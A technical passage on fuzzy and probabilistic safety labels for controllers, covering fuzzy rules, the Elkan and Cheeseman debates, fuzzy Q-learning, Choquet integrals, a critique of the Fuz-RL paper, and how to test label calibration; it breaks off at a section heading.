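A fuzzy controller is a list of rules in everyday words. The output is usually a setting such as a steering angle or a speed, but it can also be a danger level. Suppose the operator writes two rules:

- If the cart is near the edge and the floor is wet, danger is high (0.9).
- If the cart is not near the edge, danger is low (0.1).

The controller handles them in three steps.

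1. It converts the measurements into degrees. At 25 cm with half a millimetre of water, "near" is 0.7 and "wet" is 0.5.
2. It works out how strongly each rule applies. The first rule has a strength of 0.5, the smaller of 0.7 and 0.5. The second has a strength of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.
3. It averages the conclusions, weighted by strength: (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.6.

Rules that conclude with a number or a formula are called Takagi–Sugeno rules, after the two engineers who proposed them in 1985. In Mamdani rules, which date from Ebrahim Mamdani's work in the 1970s, the conclusion is a fuzzy set. For example, a danger level z between 0 and 1 could count as "high" to degree z and as "low" to degree 1 − z. The controller caps each set at the strength of its rule, takes the larger degree at every level, and outputs the centre of gravity of the resulting shape. Mamdani rules let an operator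 write the conclusions as well as the conditions in words, but Takagi–Sugeno rules need less calculation.

Engineers can also choose the formula for "and". A common alternative to taking the minimum of the degrees is to multiply them. The table shows the cart's danger level under three designs that all use the operator's two rules.

| Design | Danger level |
|---|---|
| Takagi–Sugeno, "and" as minimum | 0.60 |
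| Takagi–Sugeno, "and" as product | 0.53 |
| Mamdani, "and" as minimum | 0.56 |

A gap in the rules can do far more harm than the choice of formula. On a dry floor 15 cm from the edge, the first rule has a strength of 0 and the second 0.1. Only the second rule counts, so the danger level is 0.1, the lowest value these rules can produce. At 10 cm or less on the same floor, neither rule applies and the formula divides 0 by 0. A third rule, "if the cart is near the edge and the floor is not wet, danger is 0.6", raises the label at 15 cm to 0.55 and leaves the original example at 0.60. With only two inputs, the gap is easy to find. Ye, Yung and Wang (2003), in *A Fuzzy Controller With Supervised Learning Assisted Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, note that it is difficult to keep a hand-written rule base correct, consistent and complete, and their obstacle-avoidance controller learns its rules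 instead.

### Why 0.6 is not a chance of falling

The danger level of 0.6 comes from a distance, a depth of water and two numbers that the operator chose. The calculation uses no record of falls. If the operator had written 0.5 and 0 instead of 0.9 and 0.1 in the two original rules, the danger level would be 0.31, but the cart would fall just as often.

Degrees and probabilities also combine differently. At 35 cm, the cart is near the edge to degree 0.5 and not near to degree 0.5, so under the minimum rule it is "near and not near" to degree 0.5. By contrast, the probability that a statement and its negation are both true is always 0.

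Critics of fuzzy logic object that it can make a statement and its negation both partly true. *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (Elkan, Berenji and colleagues, 1994) contains an article by the computer scientist Charles Elkan and replies from other researchers. In one reply, deSilva and Attikiouzel describe a passenger whose plane has crashed somewhere remote. With no news of survivors, someone might give "alive" a degree of 0.5. The minimum rule then makes the passenger both dead and alive to degree 0.5, which is absurd. Dubois, Prade and Smets, writing in the same issue, give the example of a person 1.75 metres tall, who may well be both tall and not tall to degree 0.5.

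Both examples are sound. The passenger is either dead or alive, and we just don't know which. The person's height is known exactly, but the word "tall" has no sharp boundary. "The cart will fall" is like the passenger example, because by the end of the run the cart has either fallen or not. "The cart is near the edge" is like the height example, because "near" has no sharp boundary either.

The difference matters more over a long run. If each of 100 steps is safe to degree 0.99, then under the minimum rule the whole run is also safe to degree 0.99. If each step has a 99% probability of being safe and the steps are independent, the run has a 37% chance of ending without an accident.

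If 100 steps are each 99% likely to be safe but may not be independent, the probability that all of them are safe can be anywhere from 0 to 99%. Taking the minimum of the individual probabilities gives the upper end of this range, which is correct only if the same rare circumstance makes all the steps dangerous. Treating fuzzy degrees as probabilities and combining them with the minimum therefore gives the most optimistic answer possible.

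Multiplying the degrees doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the cart stays 59.5 cm from the edge, so that it is "clear of the edge" to degree 0.99 at each of 100 positions. The product for the whole route would be 0.37, although the cart was never near the edge. The minimum, 0.99, is more sensible here because it describes the worst moment of the run.

### Is probability enough?

*In Defense of Probability* (Cheeseman, 1985) argues that AI researchers don't need fuzzy logic or other new ways of handling uncertainty, and calls them "at best unnecessary and at worst misleading". In Cheeseman's view, people invented these methods because they thought of probability only as a frequency. A frequency requires repeated trials, and one success in one trial would make the next success certain. Cheeseman instead defines probability as a measure of belief in a statement given particular evidence, which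 also applies to events that have never happened. *Probabilistic vs. Fuzzy Reasoning* (Cheeseman, 1985) adds that where the fuzzy and probabilistic calculations differ, the probabilistic one assumes less information.

Lindley (1987), in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, went further and challenged supporters of the alternatives to find anything that probability couldn't do better. Lindley's 1982 argument was based on scoring rules, which penalise a forecast according to how far it is from what happened. Suppose a label gives 0.6 to "the cart falls" and 0.6 to "the cart doesn't fall", and the penalty is the sum of the squared errors. Whichever happens, the penalty is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. A label that gave 0.5 to both would do better in either case, with a penalty of 0.50.

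Goodman, Nguyen and Rogers, in *On the Scoring Approach to Admissibility of Uncertainty Measures in Expert Systems*, reworked Lindley's 1982 argument and found that, besides probability, some measures used in fuzzy logic pass the test when the penalties are added together. Molinari (2023), in *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability*, extends Lindley's argument to several non-classical logics, but only those in which every statement ends up with a truth value of 0 or 1. This includes statements like "the cart falls", but "the cart is near the edge" may end up with a truth value of 0.7, and it isn't obvious what to score a forecast against in that case.

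Supporters of fuzzy logic replied that vagueness isn't a kind of uncertainty. In *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI*, Zadeh (1985) asks how ordinary probability would represent "it is very likely that Mary is young", in which both "likely" and "young" are vague. Dubois and Prade (2013) use the same example to make the distinction in *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories*, a reply to Cheeseman written in the late 1980s. If we know that Mary is 30, "Mary is young" may be partly true, even though we are certain of her age. But "Mary is 30" is either true or false, and we don't know which if we know only that she is young.

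Their reply also offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Cheeseman had described vagueness as uncertainty about meaning, and Dubois and Prade accept this. The degree to which 30 counts as young is then the probability that a person's idea of "young" includes 30. For the cart, we could ask ten operators how close to the edge counts as near. If seven include 25 cm, then 25 cm counts as near to degree 0.7. This gives the membership function a basis in data, but the 0.7 is a probability about how operators use the word "near", so asking more operators would not tell us how often carts fall.

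Probability and fuzzy degrees can also appear in one calculation. Zadeh defined the probability of a vague event as its average membership degree. If a poor distance sensor leaves a 50% chance that the cart is at 25 cm (degree 0.7) and a 50% chance that it is at 45 cm (degree 0.3), the probability of "near the edge" is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5. A better sensor would move this figure to 0.7 or 0.3 but not to 0 or 1. *Probability Theory and Fuzzy Logic* (Zadeh, 2002) describes the two theories as complementary rather than competitive.

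The two camps disagree less about safety labels than their language suggests. A fall either happens or doesn't, so Lindley's and Cheeseman's arguments apply, and its label should be a probability or a bound on one. Their arguments don't show how to write down an instruction such as "stay well clear of pedestrians", but a membership function is a reasonable way to do it.

### Why fuzzy controllers work

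By the early 1990s, fuzzy controllers had become a commercial success. Matsushita used one to steady the picture in a camcorder, and Honda put one, called "grade logic" in its brochures, in the automatic transmission of the 1994 Accord. In the conference version of *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*, Elkan (1993) argued that this success had little to do with fuzzy logic itself.

Elkan's first argument is a theorem. Suppose "not", "and" and "or" follow Zadeh's rules, and logically equivalent statements must always have the same degree. For a certain plausible notion of equivalence, every statement must then have one of only two degrees, which defeats the purpose of fuzzy logic. A safety rule for the cart shows where the trouble comes from. It can take two forms that are equivalent in ordinary logic:

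- The cart is never fast without being clear of the edge.
- The cart is clear of the edge, or it is neither fast nor clear.

When the cart is standing still, it is fast to degree 0. If it is also clear of the edge to degree 0.5, it satisfies the first form to degree 1 − min(0, 0.5) = 1, but the second only to degree max(0.5, min(1, 0.5)) = 0.5.

Zadeh and the team of Dubois, Prade and Smets reply in Elkan and colleagues that this equivalence depends on every statement being either true or false. Fuzzy logic deliberately drops that assumption, so the two forms needn't agree and fuzzy logic doesn't collapse into two-valued logic. The replies are right about the mathematics, but the theorem still matters in practice. Some rewritings are safe in fuzzy logic, such as replacing "not (near or wet)" with "not near and not wet", but others can change the label, so a programmer who tidies up fuzzy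 safety rules has to test them again.

Elkan's second argument is empirical. A search of databases covering more than 1.3 million publications found no reports of fuzzy expert systems in actual use. These are programs that reason through a complex task, such as diagnosis, and rely mainly on fuzzy logic to handle uncertainty. Nearly all the successful fuzzy systems were controllers. Most had fewer than 100 rules, and often fewer than 20. Their rules led directly from sensor readings to settings, and no rule used another's conclusion as a condition. Engineers or learning algorithms had tuned the numbers until the machine performed well. Elkan concluded that a small, well-tuned set of numerical rules would work about equally well with a formalism other than fuzzy logic.

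Several replies dispute this. Dubois, Prade and Smets, like Zadeh, cite Cadiag-2, a fuzzy expert system for medical diagnosis. Hamid Berenji, who worked on fuzzy control at a NASA research centre, argues that so few rules are enough because each fuzzy set covers a wide range of values and the controller interpolates between them. Berenji also cites controllers with several levels, where the result of one level feeds into the next.

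B. Chandrasekaran's reply supports Elkan with a case from outside fuzzy logic. Mycin, a medical expert system from the 1970s, attached a certainty number to each conclusion. When researchers made these numbers much coarser, the program solved the same cases just as well. Its performance depended on its medical knowledge and hardly at all on how it combined the numbers. In *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, Serchuk rejects Elkan's sharp distinction between controllers and expert systems, but adds that supporters of fuzzy logic still have to make a positive case for using it.

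The cart's danger levels fit Elkan's explanation fairly well. The three designs gave 0.53, 0.56 and 0.60, and an engineer could remove these differences by adjusting the numbers in the rules. But tuning needs feedback, and a cart that falls once in 1,000 runs gives hardly any, while a camcorder stabiliser gives some with every shaky frame. A good record in everyday control is therefore weak evidence that a fuzzy label tracks rare accidents.

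### Learning degrees of safety

Nowé and Vepa (1993) described a reinforcement learning algorithm that builds a fuzzy controller around a notion of "safety", which they postulate and the algorithm then learns step by step. Safety in this sense is closely related to controllability, roughly whether the available actions can still bring the system where it should go, and takes the controller's physical limits into account. It resembles the zero-tolerance labels, under which a state is safe if the controller can still avoid an accident from there.

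However, their notion of safety also includes cost and performance. A single value that combines all three can be a good basis for choosing actions, but it is a poor safety label because an auditor can't tell whether a drop in the value means the state has become more dangerous or only more expensive.

In 1997, Pierre-Yves Glorennec and Lionel Jouffe presented fuzzy Q-learning, an algorithm that learns the conclusions of fuzzy rules. A person supplies the conditions, such as "near the edge" and "not near", and a few candidate actions for each rule. Conditions can hold to a degree, so a cart might be near the edge to degree 0.7. For each candidate action, the algorithm keeps a score, q, that estimates the future reward after choosing it.

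1. Each rule picks one of its candidates, usually the one with the highest score. Say the "near" rule picks steering 20 degrees away from the edge, with a score of 4, and the "not near" rule picks going straight ahead, with a score of 6.
2. The cart steers by the weighted average, 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 0 = 14 degrees. The expected reward is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.6.
3. The cart then receives a reward of 1 and reaches a state worth 5. If future reward counts for 90%, the result is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, which is 0.9 more than expected.
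4. Both scores go up in proportion to how strongly their rules applied. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.063 and the second by 0.027.

The method handles continuous distances without a huge table, because two rules and a few candidates cover every position. Dahmani and Benyettou, in *Fuzzy Reinforcement Learning Rectilinear Follow-up of Trajectory per Robot*, used it to teach a robot to follow a straight path. The number of rules grows quickly with more inputs. Six inputs with five terms each ("very near", "near" and so on) have 15,625 combinations. Ye, Yung and Wang warn that reinforcement learning alone may not train such a rule base sufficiently, so they add supervised learning.

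The same method can estimate the probability of a violation. Each score then estimates the chance of a fall instead of the future reward, and the candidate with the lowest score ranks first in each rule. The update target is 1 after a fall and otherwise the lowest estimate in the next state, as in the recursion for known dynamics. If the scores settle at 0.08 for the "near" rule and 0.01 for the "not near" rule, the label at 25 cm is 0.7 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 5.9%. The membership degrees only interpolate between the two scores, so the result is an estimated chance of a fall. This estimate can be badly wrong if the true risk jumps instead of changing smoothly. For instance, if the cart falls only when a wheel comes within 5 cm of the edge, the "near" rule averages this danger over the whole range up to 60 cm.

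Fuzzy degrees can also be part of the reward. *Adaptive fuzzy control of satellite attitude by reinforcement learning* (Babuska, Van Buijtenen and colleagues, 1998) describes an algorithm that tuned a fuzzy controller to reduce a persistent oscillation that noisy sensors caused in a satellite's orientation. The algorithm used no model of the satellite or the sensors. Its reward combined two goals so that a good result on one couldn't make up for a bad result on the other.

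The minimum has this property, unlike the average. If a cart is fast to degree 0.9 but safely placed only to degree 0.2, the average is 0.55 and the minimum is 0.2. An agent trained on the average can gain by trading safety for speed, like the agent on the lava grid that earned a reasonable reward despite its accidents. An agent trained on the minimum gains nothing from more speed until its position improves. But this applies only to the reward for a single step. Over a long run, a few very bad steps can still have little effect on the total reward.

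### Where fuzzy labels are useful

Gradual intervention is probably the best use of a fuzzy label. The cart has to take either the ledge or the detour, but it can move at any speed. Suppose a supervisor limits the speed to (1 − danger level) × 1.5 metres per second, so a danger level of 0.6 allows 0.6 metres per second. If the cart is 35 cm from the edge and its sensor readings vary by 2 cm either way, a yes-or-no label with its boundary at 35 cm would keep switching the brakes on and off, while the degree for "near" would vary only between 0.46 and 0.54. The encyclopedia article *Fuzzy Logic* attributes the popularity of fuzzy controllers to this smoothness and to rules that people can easily read and improve by trial and error.

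Interpolation is dangerous when the actions between two safe ones are unsafe. If a post stands in front of the cart, one rule may output a steering angle of 20 degrees to the left and another 20 degrees to the right. Either would avoid the post, but their average sends the cart straight into it. The shield therefore has to check the blended action, not only the output of each rule.

Fuzzy rules suit requirements that people state in vague terms, such as "slow down near children". A controller needs "near" expressed in numbers, and a membership function does this explicitly, without an arbitrary jump at, say, 3 metres. The rules need no accident records, so an operator can use them from the first day, even when data are scarce. However, their numbers will not yet have been tested.

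An operator who wants to use the label as a risk limit has to define the accident and the horizon, then count accidents. Suppose carts with a danger level between 0.5 and 0.7 have made 300 passes and fallen six times. The observed risk is 2%, with a Clopper–Pearson interval from 0.7% to 4.3%. The fuzzy label helps by sorting a huge number of possible situations into a few groups that are large enough for counting. A cautious shield would use the upper bound of 4.3% as the risk and use a danger level such as 0.6 only to identify the group.

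The measured risk, like a conformal margin, is an average over the recorded mix of situations. A cart 17.5 cm from the edge on a quarter-wet floor has the same danger level, 0.60, as the cart at 25 cm on a half-wet floor, but its true risk may be higher. A new controller that always drives closer to the edge could therefore raise the risk without changing any labels.

The operator also has to use these measured risks, rather than the danger levels, to keep a whole run within its limit. This is because under the "or" rule, danger levels of 0.6 combine to 0.6 whether the route has two crossings or 20.

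## Fuzzy measures of uncertainty in reinforcement learning

A fuzzy measure describes uncertainty about which of several clearly defined possibilities is real. It differs from a membership degree, which describes how well a vague word applies. Suppose the disturbance on the cart's next run will be either mild or severe. The measure assigns a weight from 0 to 1 to every set of possibilities, here "mild", "severe" and "mild or severe". The empty set gets 0, the full set gets 1, and adding members to a set never lowers its weight. Probabilities follow these rules too, but the probabilities of "mild" and "severe" must also add up to 1, which the weights of a fuzzy measure don't have to do. Fuzzy measures are therefore an alternative to the intervals and robust MDPs used earlier for model uncertainty.

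### Possibility theory

Zadeh introduced one kind of fuzzy measure, possibility, in 1978. A set of outcomes has the same possibility as its most possible member, and at least one outcome must have possibility 1. For the ledge at A, an operator might give "crosses" a possibility of 1 and "falls" 0.3, meaning that a fall would be fairly surprising. An operator who knows nothing would give both outcomes 1.

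In 2001, Régis Sabbadin published a version of the MDP that replaces the probabilities of the next states with possibilities. As *Qualitative Possibilistic Mixed-Observable MDPs* (2013) explains, these come from an ordered scale, so an engineer only has to rank the outcomes. Multiplying and adding make no sense on such a scale, so the value of an action needs a different formula. *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption* (2013) gives two, in which utility measures how desirable an outcome is:

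- pessimistic value = the smallest, over all outcomes, of max(1 − possibility, utility)
- optimistic value = the largest, over all outcomes, of min(possibility, utility)

Suppose a fast delivery has a utility of 1, a late one 0.6 and a fall 0. The pessimistic value is 0.7 for the ledge and 0.6 for the riskless detour, so the cart takes the ledge. If the possibility of a fall rises to 0.5, the ledge's pessimistic value drops to 0.5 and the cart takes the detour. The ledge's optimistic value stays at 1 whatever the possibility of a fall. *Qualitative Possibilistic Mixed-Observable MDPs* uses the optimistic formula, based on advice that it suits problems with no risk of getting stuck in an unsatisfactory state. A cart that falls is stuck in such a state, so the optimistic formula is a poor basis for safety labels.

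Possibility measures are convenient when the controller can't observe the state directly and has to track its beliefs about it. Sabbadin (2013), in *A Possibilistic Model for Qualitative Sequential Decision Problems under Uncertainty*, points out that with them the number of possible beliefs remains finite, though exponentially larger than the number of states.

But possibilities, like fuzzy danger levels, don't accumulate over a run. If the possibility of a fall is 0.3 at each ledge, it is also 0.3 for a route with 20 ledges.

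### The λ-measure and the Choquet integral

A general fuzzy measure over ten possibilities needs a weight for each of 1,024 sets. The λ-measure, which Michio Sugeno proposed in the 1970s, needs only ten weights, one per possibility. A formula gives the rest for any two sets A and B with no members in common:

m(A or B) = m(A) + m(B) + λ × m(A) × m(B)

The full set must have weight 1, and this determines λ. If "mild" and "severe" have a weight of 0.3 each, then 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.09λ = 1, so λ = 4.44. *Uncertainty measures* (2021) distinguishes three cases. If the individual weights add up to less than 1, as here, they are lower limits on probabilities. If they add up to exactly 1, λ is 0 and the measure is an ordinary probability. If they add up to more than 1, they are upper limits.

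The Choquet integral replaces the weighted average when the weights aren't additive. *Search for Choquet-optimal paths under uncertainty* (2012) describes how to compute it: start from the worst value, which is guaranteed, and add each possible improvement multiplied by the weight of the set in which it occurs. If the cart can expect a future reward of 10 under a mild disturbance and 2 under a severe one, and the mild disturbance has a weight of 0.3, the integral is 2 + 8 × 0.3 = 4.4. An equally weighted average would be 6, and the worst case is 2.

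We can get the same 4.4 without a fuzzy measure. If each disturbance has a probability of at least 0.3, the probability of the mild one lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The least favourable choice is 0.3, which gives 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4.

The core of a fuzzy measure is the set of probability distributions that give every event at least the value the measure gives it. *Choquet integral in decision analysis* (2016) notes that if the measure is convex (for a λ-measure, if λ is at least 0), the Choquet integral is the lowest average over the core. A convex fuzzy measure therefore amounts to a set of probability distributions, like those in a robust MDP. But with three or more possibilities, some sets of distributions don't correspond to any fuzzy measure.

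The cautious label for a risk is its highest average over the allowed probabilities. Suppose the chance of a fall is 2% under a mild disturbance and 20% under a severe one, and the disturbance is severe on 30% to 70% of runs. The cautious label is then 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 14.6%. The Choquet integral gives the same label with the dual measure, which weights each set by 1 minus the original weight of everything outside it. An operator will probably find the 30% to 70% range easier to compare with weather records than the fuzzy measure's parameter, λ = 4.44.

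### How Fuz-RL works

Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fuz-RL*, bring the λ-measure and the Choquet integral into safe reinforcement learning. Wan and colleagues presented the method at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. It changes how an existing algorithm estimates future rewards and costs during training, and doesn't add a shield. In theory, it sorts the possible models of the system into K levels according to their distance from the best estimate and assigns a fuzzy measure to the levels. The "fuzzy Bellman operator" then updates the value of each state:

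new value of s = the average, over the policy's actions a, of r(s, a) + γ × (Choquet integral, over the models, of the expected value of the next state)

Here r is the immediate reward and γ is the discount factor. If r = 1, γ = 0.9 and the integral is 4.4, the new value is 4.96.

Wan and colleagues prove that repeating this update leads to a single answer, but their proof incorrectly treats the integral as linear. For example, values of 10 and 2 under the two disturbances give an integral of 4.4, and so do values of 2 and 10. Adding the two pairs gives 12 under both disturbances, and the integral of that sum is 12, not 8.8. The result is still correct because it needs only two properties, both listed in *The Choquet integral of log-convex functions*: raising the values never lowers the integral, and adding a constant to all values adds the same constant to the integral.

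The program adds random noise to the next state instead of building alternative models. It adds more noise at higher levels and averages the estimated value of five noisy copies per level. A neural network outputs the K weights for each state. The program does the same for costs, using the dual measure, and trains the policy to earn reward while keeping the estimated cost below a limit.

The paper uses a fuzzy measure because several disturbances together can do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. In the λ-measure, however, "A or B" means that the true model belongs to one of two groups, not that two disturbances happen at once. Extra harm from a combination would lower the future value, such as the 2 in the example, whereas the weights express how little anyone knows about which level applies.

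### Conditions that contain the conclusion

The main theorem equates training with the fuzzy measure to robust optimisation, which maximises reward under the worst model while keeping the cost within its limit under the worst model for cost. This would be useful because the program wouldn't have to search for the worst model. The theorem has three conditions:

1. The core contains only models from the uncertainty set.
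2. The core contains the model with the lowest reward.
3. The core contains the model with the highest cost.

The theorem follows almost immediately from these conditions, because a subset that contains the worst member of a larger set has the same worst case as that set. Finding a measure that meets the conditions is the hard part.

According to the proof, the network ensures this by giving every level a weight above 0, but positive weights have the opposite effect. If "mild" has a weight of 0.3, every probability distribution in the core gives a mild disturbance a probability of at least 0.3. The core therefore excludes the case where a severe disturbance is certain, and the integral is 4.4 instead of the worst case of 2. To get 2, "mild" would need a weight of 0, and "severe" would then need a weight of 1 for the full set to have measure 1. Setting these weights requires already knowing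 which level is worst. If one level had the lowest reward and another the highest cost, no λ-measure could meet both conditions.

One of the paper's experiments is also evidence against equivalence. On a simple simulated system with a position and a speed, Fuz-RL earned 2.17 times as much reward as a worst-case method and stayed safe 97% of the time. Two equivalent methods should have earned the same reward, although the worst-case method in this test used a safety barrier and may not match the theorem's version exactly. More accurately, a convex fuzzy measure protects against a smaller set of models than the full worst case does. That can be a sensible compromise, but it lacks the worst-case guarantee.

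### Cautious, neutral or optimistic

A more basic problem is that the program, as described, passes the network's weights through a softmax, which makes them add up to 1. This makes λ 0 and the Choquet integral an ordinary weighted average. The program then keeps each weight between 0.0001 and 0.9999, but with ten or fifteen levels this changes the total by little more than 0.001.

The proof in the appendix mentions a sigmoid instead, which maps each weight separately to a value between 0 and 1. An untrained network would then typically produce weights near 0.5, and ten of these add up to about 5. The weights would be upper limits, λ would be close to −1, and the measure would not be convex, although the theorem requires convexity.

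Another problem is that Wan and colleagues sort the reward values in the integral from highest to lowest but don't change the rest of the formula to match. The usual version, which *Research on Evaluation of Meteorological Disaster Governance Capabilities in Mainland China* also uses, sorts the values from lowest to highest. The table shows the result of Wan and colleagues' version for future values of 10 and 2.

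| Weights of "mild" and "severe" | Usual formula | Formula as printed in *Fuz-RL* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 each | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| 0.5 each, as from a softmax | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 each | 6.8 | 5.2 |

The printed formula gives the most favourable average in the core when the weights are 0.3. When the weights add up to more than 1, which a sigmoid can produce, the two deviations cancel out and the estimate is cautious again. The printed cost formula can't be right under any reading, because it gives 1.5 when the weights are 0.3 and the cost is 5 under both disturbances. Changing one index fixes it, so this is probably a misprint.

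The paper therefore doesn't show whether the tested program was cautious, neutral or optimistic. Anyone reusing the method can check the released code for the function that produces the weights and for the sorting order. The network's training doesn't favour caution either, since it adjusts the weights until the estimates match the rewards and costs that the agent received.

### The cart-pole and quadrotor tests

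Wan and colleagues compared their program's results with those of three existing algorithms, PPO-Lagrangian, CUP and CPPO. The simulated tasks were to balance a pole on a cart and to fly a quadrotor, either holding a position or following a path. The pole had to stay within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of upright, and the quadrotor had to stay between two heights. In separate tests, the team added noise to the observations, pushed the system for 80 steps, or changed physical properties such as the pole's length. The table shows some of the violation rates with their standard deviations. Each rate is an average over ten episodes with each of ten random seeds.

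| Task and disturbance | Algorithm | Without Fuz-RL | With Fuz-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, holding position, noisy observations | CPPO | 0.47 ± 0.10 | 0.32 ± 0.10 |
| Cart-pole, holding position, pushes | PPO-Lagrangian | 0.27 ± 0.14 | 0.24 ± 0.12 |
| Cart-pole, following a path, noisy observations | PPO-Lagrangian | 0.35 ± 0.14 | 0.38 ± 0.16 |
| Quadrotor, following a path, noisy observations | CPPO | 0.77 ± 0.04 | 0.47 ± 0.05 |
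| Quadrotor, following a path, pushes | CUP | 0.37 ± 0.13 | 0.33 ± 0.09 |

The violation rate fell in 29 of the 36 comparisons, stayed the same in five and rose in two. Reward usually rose as well. The reduction in violation rate was larger than both standard deviations in only six cases. Smaller differences can still be real, because the standard deviations describe the spread between runs, and an average over many runs varies less than a single run. The consistent direction is better evidence of an effect than most of the individual differences.

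Fuz-RL compares less favourably with RAMU, an existing robust method. It earned more reward in 83.3% of cases but had a lower violation rate in only 52.8%. Many of the rates also remained high even with Fuz-RL, such as 0.67 for CPPO when the quadrotor was pushed while following a path.

The team also varied the number of noise levels. A single level led to many violations, 25 levels reduced the reward, and 5 to 15 worked best. This suggests that several noise levels help, but the team didn't test fixed, equal weights on the same noisy states, so the gains could come entirely from averaging over noise.

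## Testing whether the labels can be trusted

Violation counts like those in the Fuz-RL tests show how often a finished controller fails, but not whether the labels behind its choices are right. A cautious controller can stay safe with bad labels, and a bolder one may then fail with the same labels. Someone who has to accept or reject a labelling can proceed as follows:

1. Before looking at any results, write down the violation, the horizon, the assumption about later actions, the operating conditions and the acceptable risk.
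2. Draw a fresh sample of state-action pairs, including some that the shield would block, and compare predicted with observed violations.
3. Train a controller with the shield in place and repeat the comparison on the actions it requests.
4. Count needless blocks as well as misses, and set the threshold from their costs.
5. Repeat steps 2 and 3 under conditions that the machine may meet in use, such as rain or a worn motor.
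6. Fix the labels, threshold and controller, and make enough complete runs to support the limit per run.

The tester should reject the labelling if a group of allowed actions turns out to be riskier than the threshold allows, or if the final runs don't support the limit. Changing the labels after a failed step requires new test data, because the old data influenced the choice of new labels.

### Calibration

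Labels are calibrated if events predicted with probability p happen in about a fraction p of cases, as Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, put it. To check this, a tester groups actions by label and counts. Suppose the cart's test gives these results:

| Label | Actions tested | Expected falls | Observed falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 12 |
| 5% | 400 | 20 | 48 |
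| 20% | 100 | 20 | 18 |

If the 5% label were right, 400 actions would lead to between 12 and 28 falls about 95% of the time, so the 48 observed falls are very unlikely to be due to chance. The true rate is probably near 12%, but a shield with a 10% threshold would let all these actions through because their label is below it.

The expected calibration error, a common summary, averages the gaps between predicted and observed rates, weighting each group by its number of actions. Here it is only 2.1 percentage points because the 1% group is large and accurate. The groups just below the threshold are worth checking separately.

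Calibrated labels can still fail to distinguish safe cases from unsafe ones. If the cart falls on 5% of all ledge passes, labelling every pass 5% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate dry ledges from wet ones. A second measure, AUROC, measures this separation as the probability that a randomly chosen safe case gets a better score than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

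The test also has to use the later actions that the label assumes. A cart that takes both ledges falls 14.5% of the time, but this doesn't refute the 5% label for the ledge at A, which assumes the detour at B.

### Why operating logs mislead

An operating log takes no extra work to collect, but it contains no outcomes for the actions that the shield blocked. Suppose the controller made 1,000 requests and the shield allowed 900, of which 18 ended in a fall. The risk for the allowed requests was 2%. The risk for all 1,000 could be from 1.8% to 11.8%, depending on how many of the 100 blocked actions would have ended in a fall.

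Retraining on such a log can make the labels worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with a two-group example. In terms of loans, every applicant would repay, but the lender's model rejects 90% of them, so the lender observes repayments only from the other 10%. The model has one adjustable number. Raising it improves the predictions for the accepted group and worsens those for the rejected group. Retraining on accepted applicants therefore pushes the number to its maximum, where the model gives rejected applicants the lowest probability of repayment it can. Retraining on all the outcomes would reduce the number to 0, and the model would treat both groups alike. Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping the rejected cases in the calculation, with lower and upper limits on their probability of repayment.

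Hospitals have the same problem when treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery outcomes they observe. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' guesses for the missing outcomes. The cart's operator can avoid guessing by testing blocked actions under supervision or in a simulator.

Checking labels against a log can also be misleading when the policy has changed since the log was recorded. Suppose the old controller crossed a ledge 300 times when it was dry, with 6 falls, and 100 times when it was wet, with 14 falls. The overall fall rate was 5%, so a 5% label for "ledge" looks calibrated. If the new controller makes three quarters of its crossings when the ledge is wet, the rate rises to 0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 14% = 11%, even though the ledge is the same and the label is still 5%.

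If the log records whether the ledge was wet, the tester can correct for this by counting each dry pass as a third of a pass and each wet pass as three. The old data then gives an estimate of 11%. This estimate is less precise because a few records now make up most of the weighted total, so the 400 passes give about as much precision as 171 unweighted ones. If the old controller never took the ledge when it was wet, weighting can't help.

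### How many clean runs are enough

If each run has a probability p of a violation, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n clean runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the violation probability is at most about 3/n. Showing that it is at most 0.1% per run takes about 3,000 clean runs.

Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it has been in the medical literature since 1975 and also applies to subgroups. If only 300 of the cart's 3,000 clean runs used a ledge, the upper limit for those runs is 1%, not 0.1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples above 30 and advises asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects. Similarly, if the cart doesn't record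 when a wheel goes over the edge, its log will be clean however often that happens.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, and the 0.1% limit requires about 4,600 clean runs. The rule gives slightly lower limits than the earlier Clopper–Pearson intervals (1.5% instead of 1.8% for 200 clean detours) because those intervals assign half of their error allowance to the lower end.

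The test is hard to pass, even for a cart that meets the limit. A cart with a true risk of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. A test that allows one failure needs about 4,740 runs, and the tester has to choose it in advance. If the tester starts with 3,000 runs and extends the test to 4,740 after a single failure, a cart with a risk of exactly 0.1% passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

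### Actions that a reward-seeking controller finds

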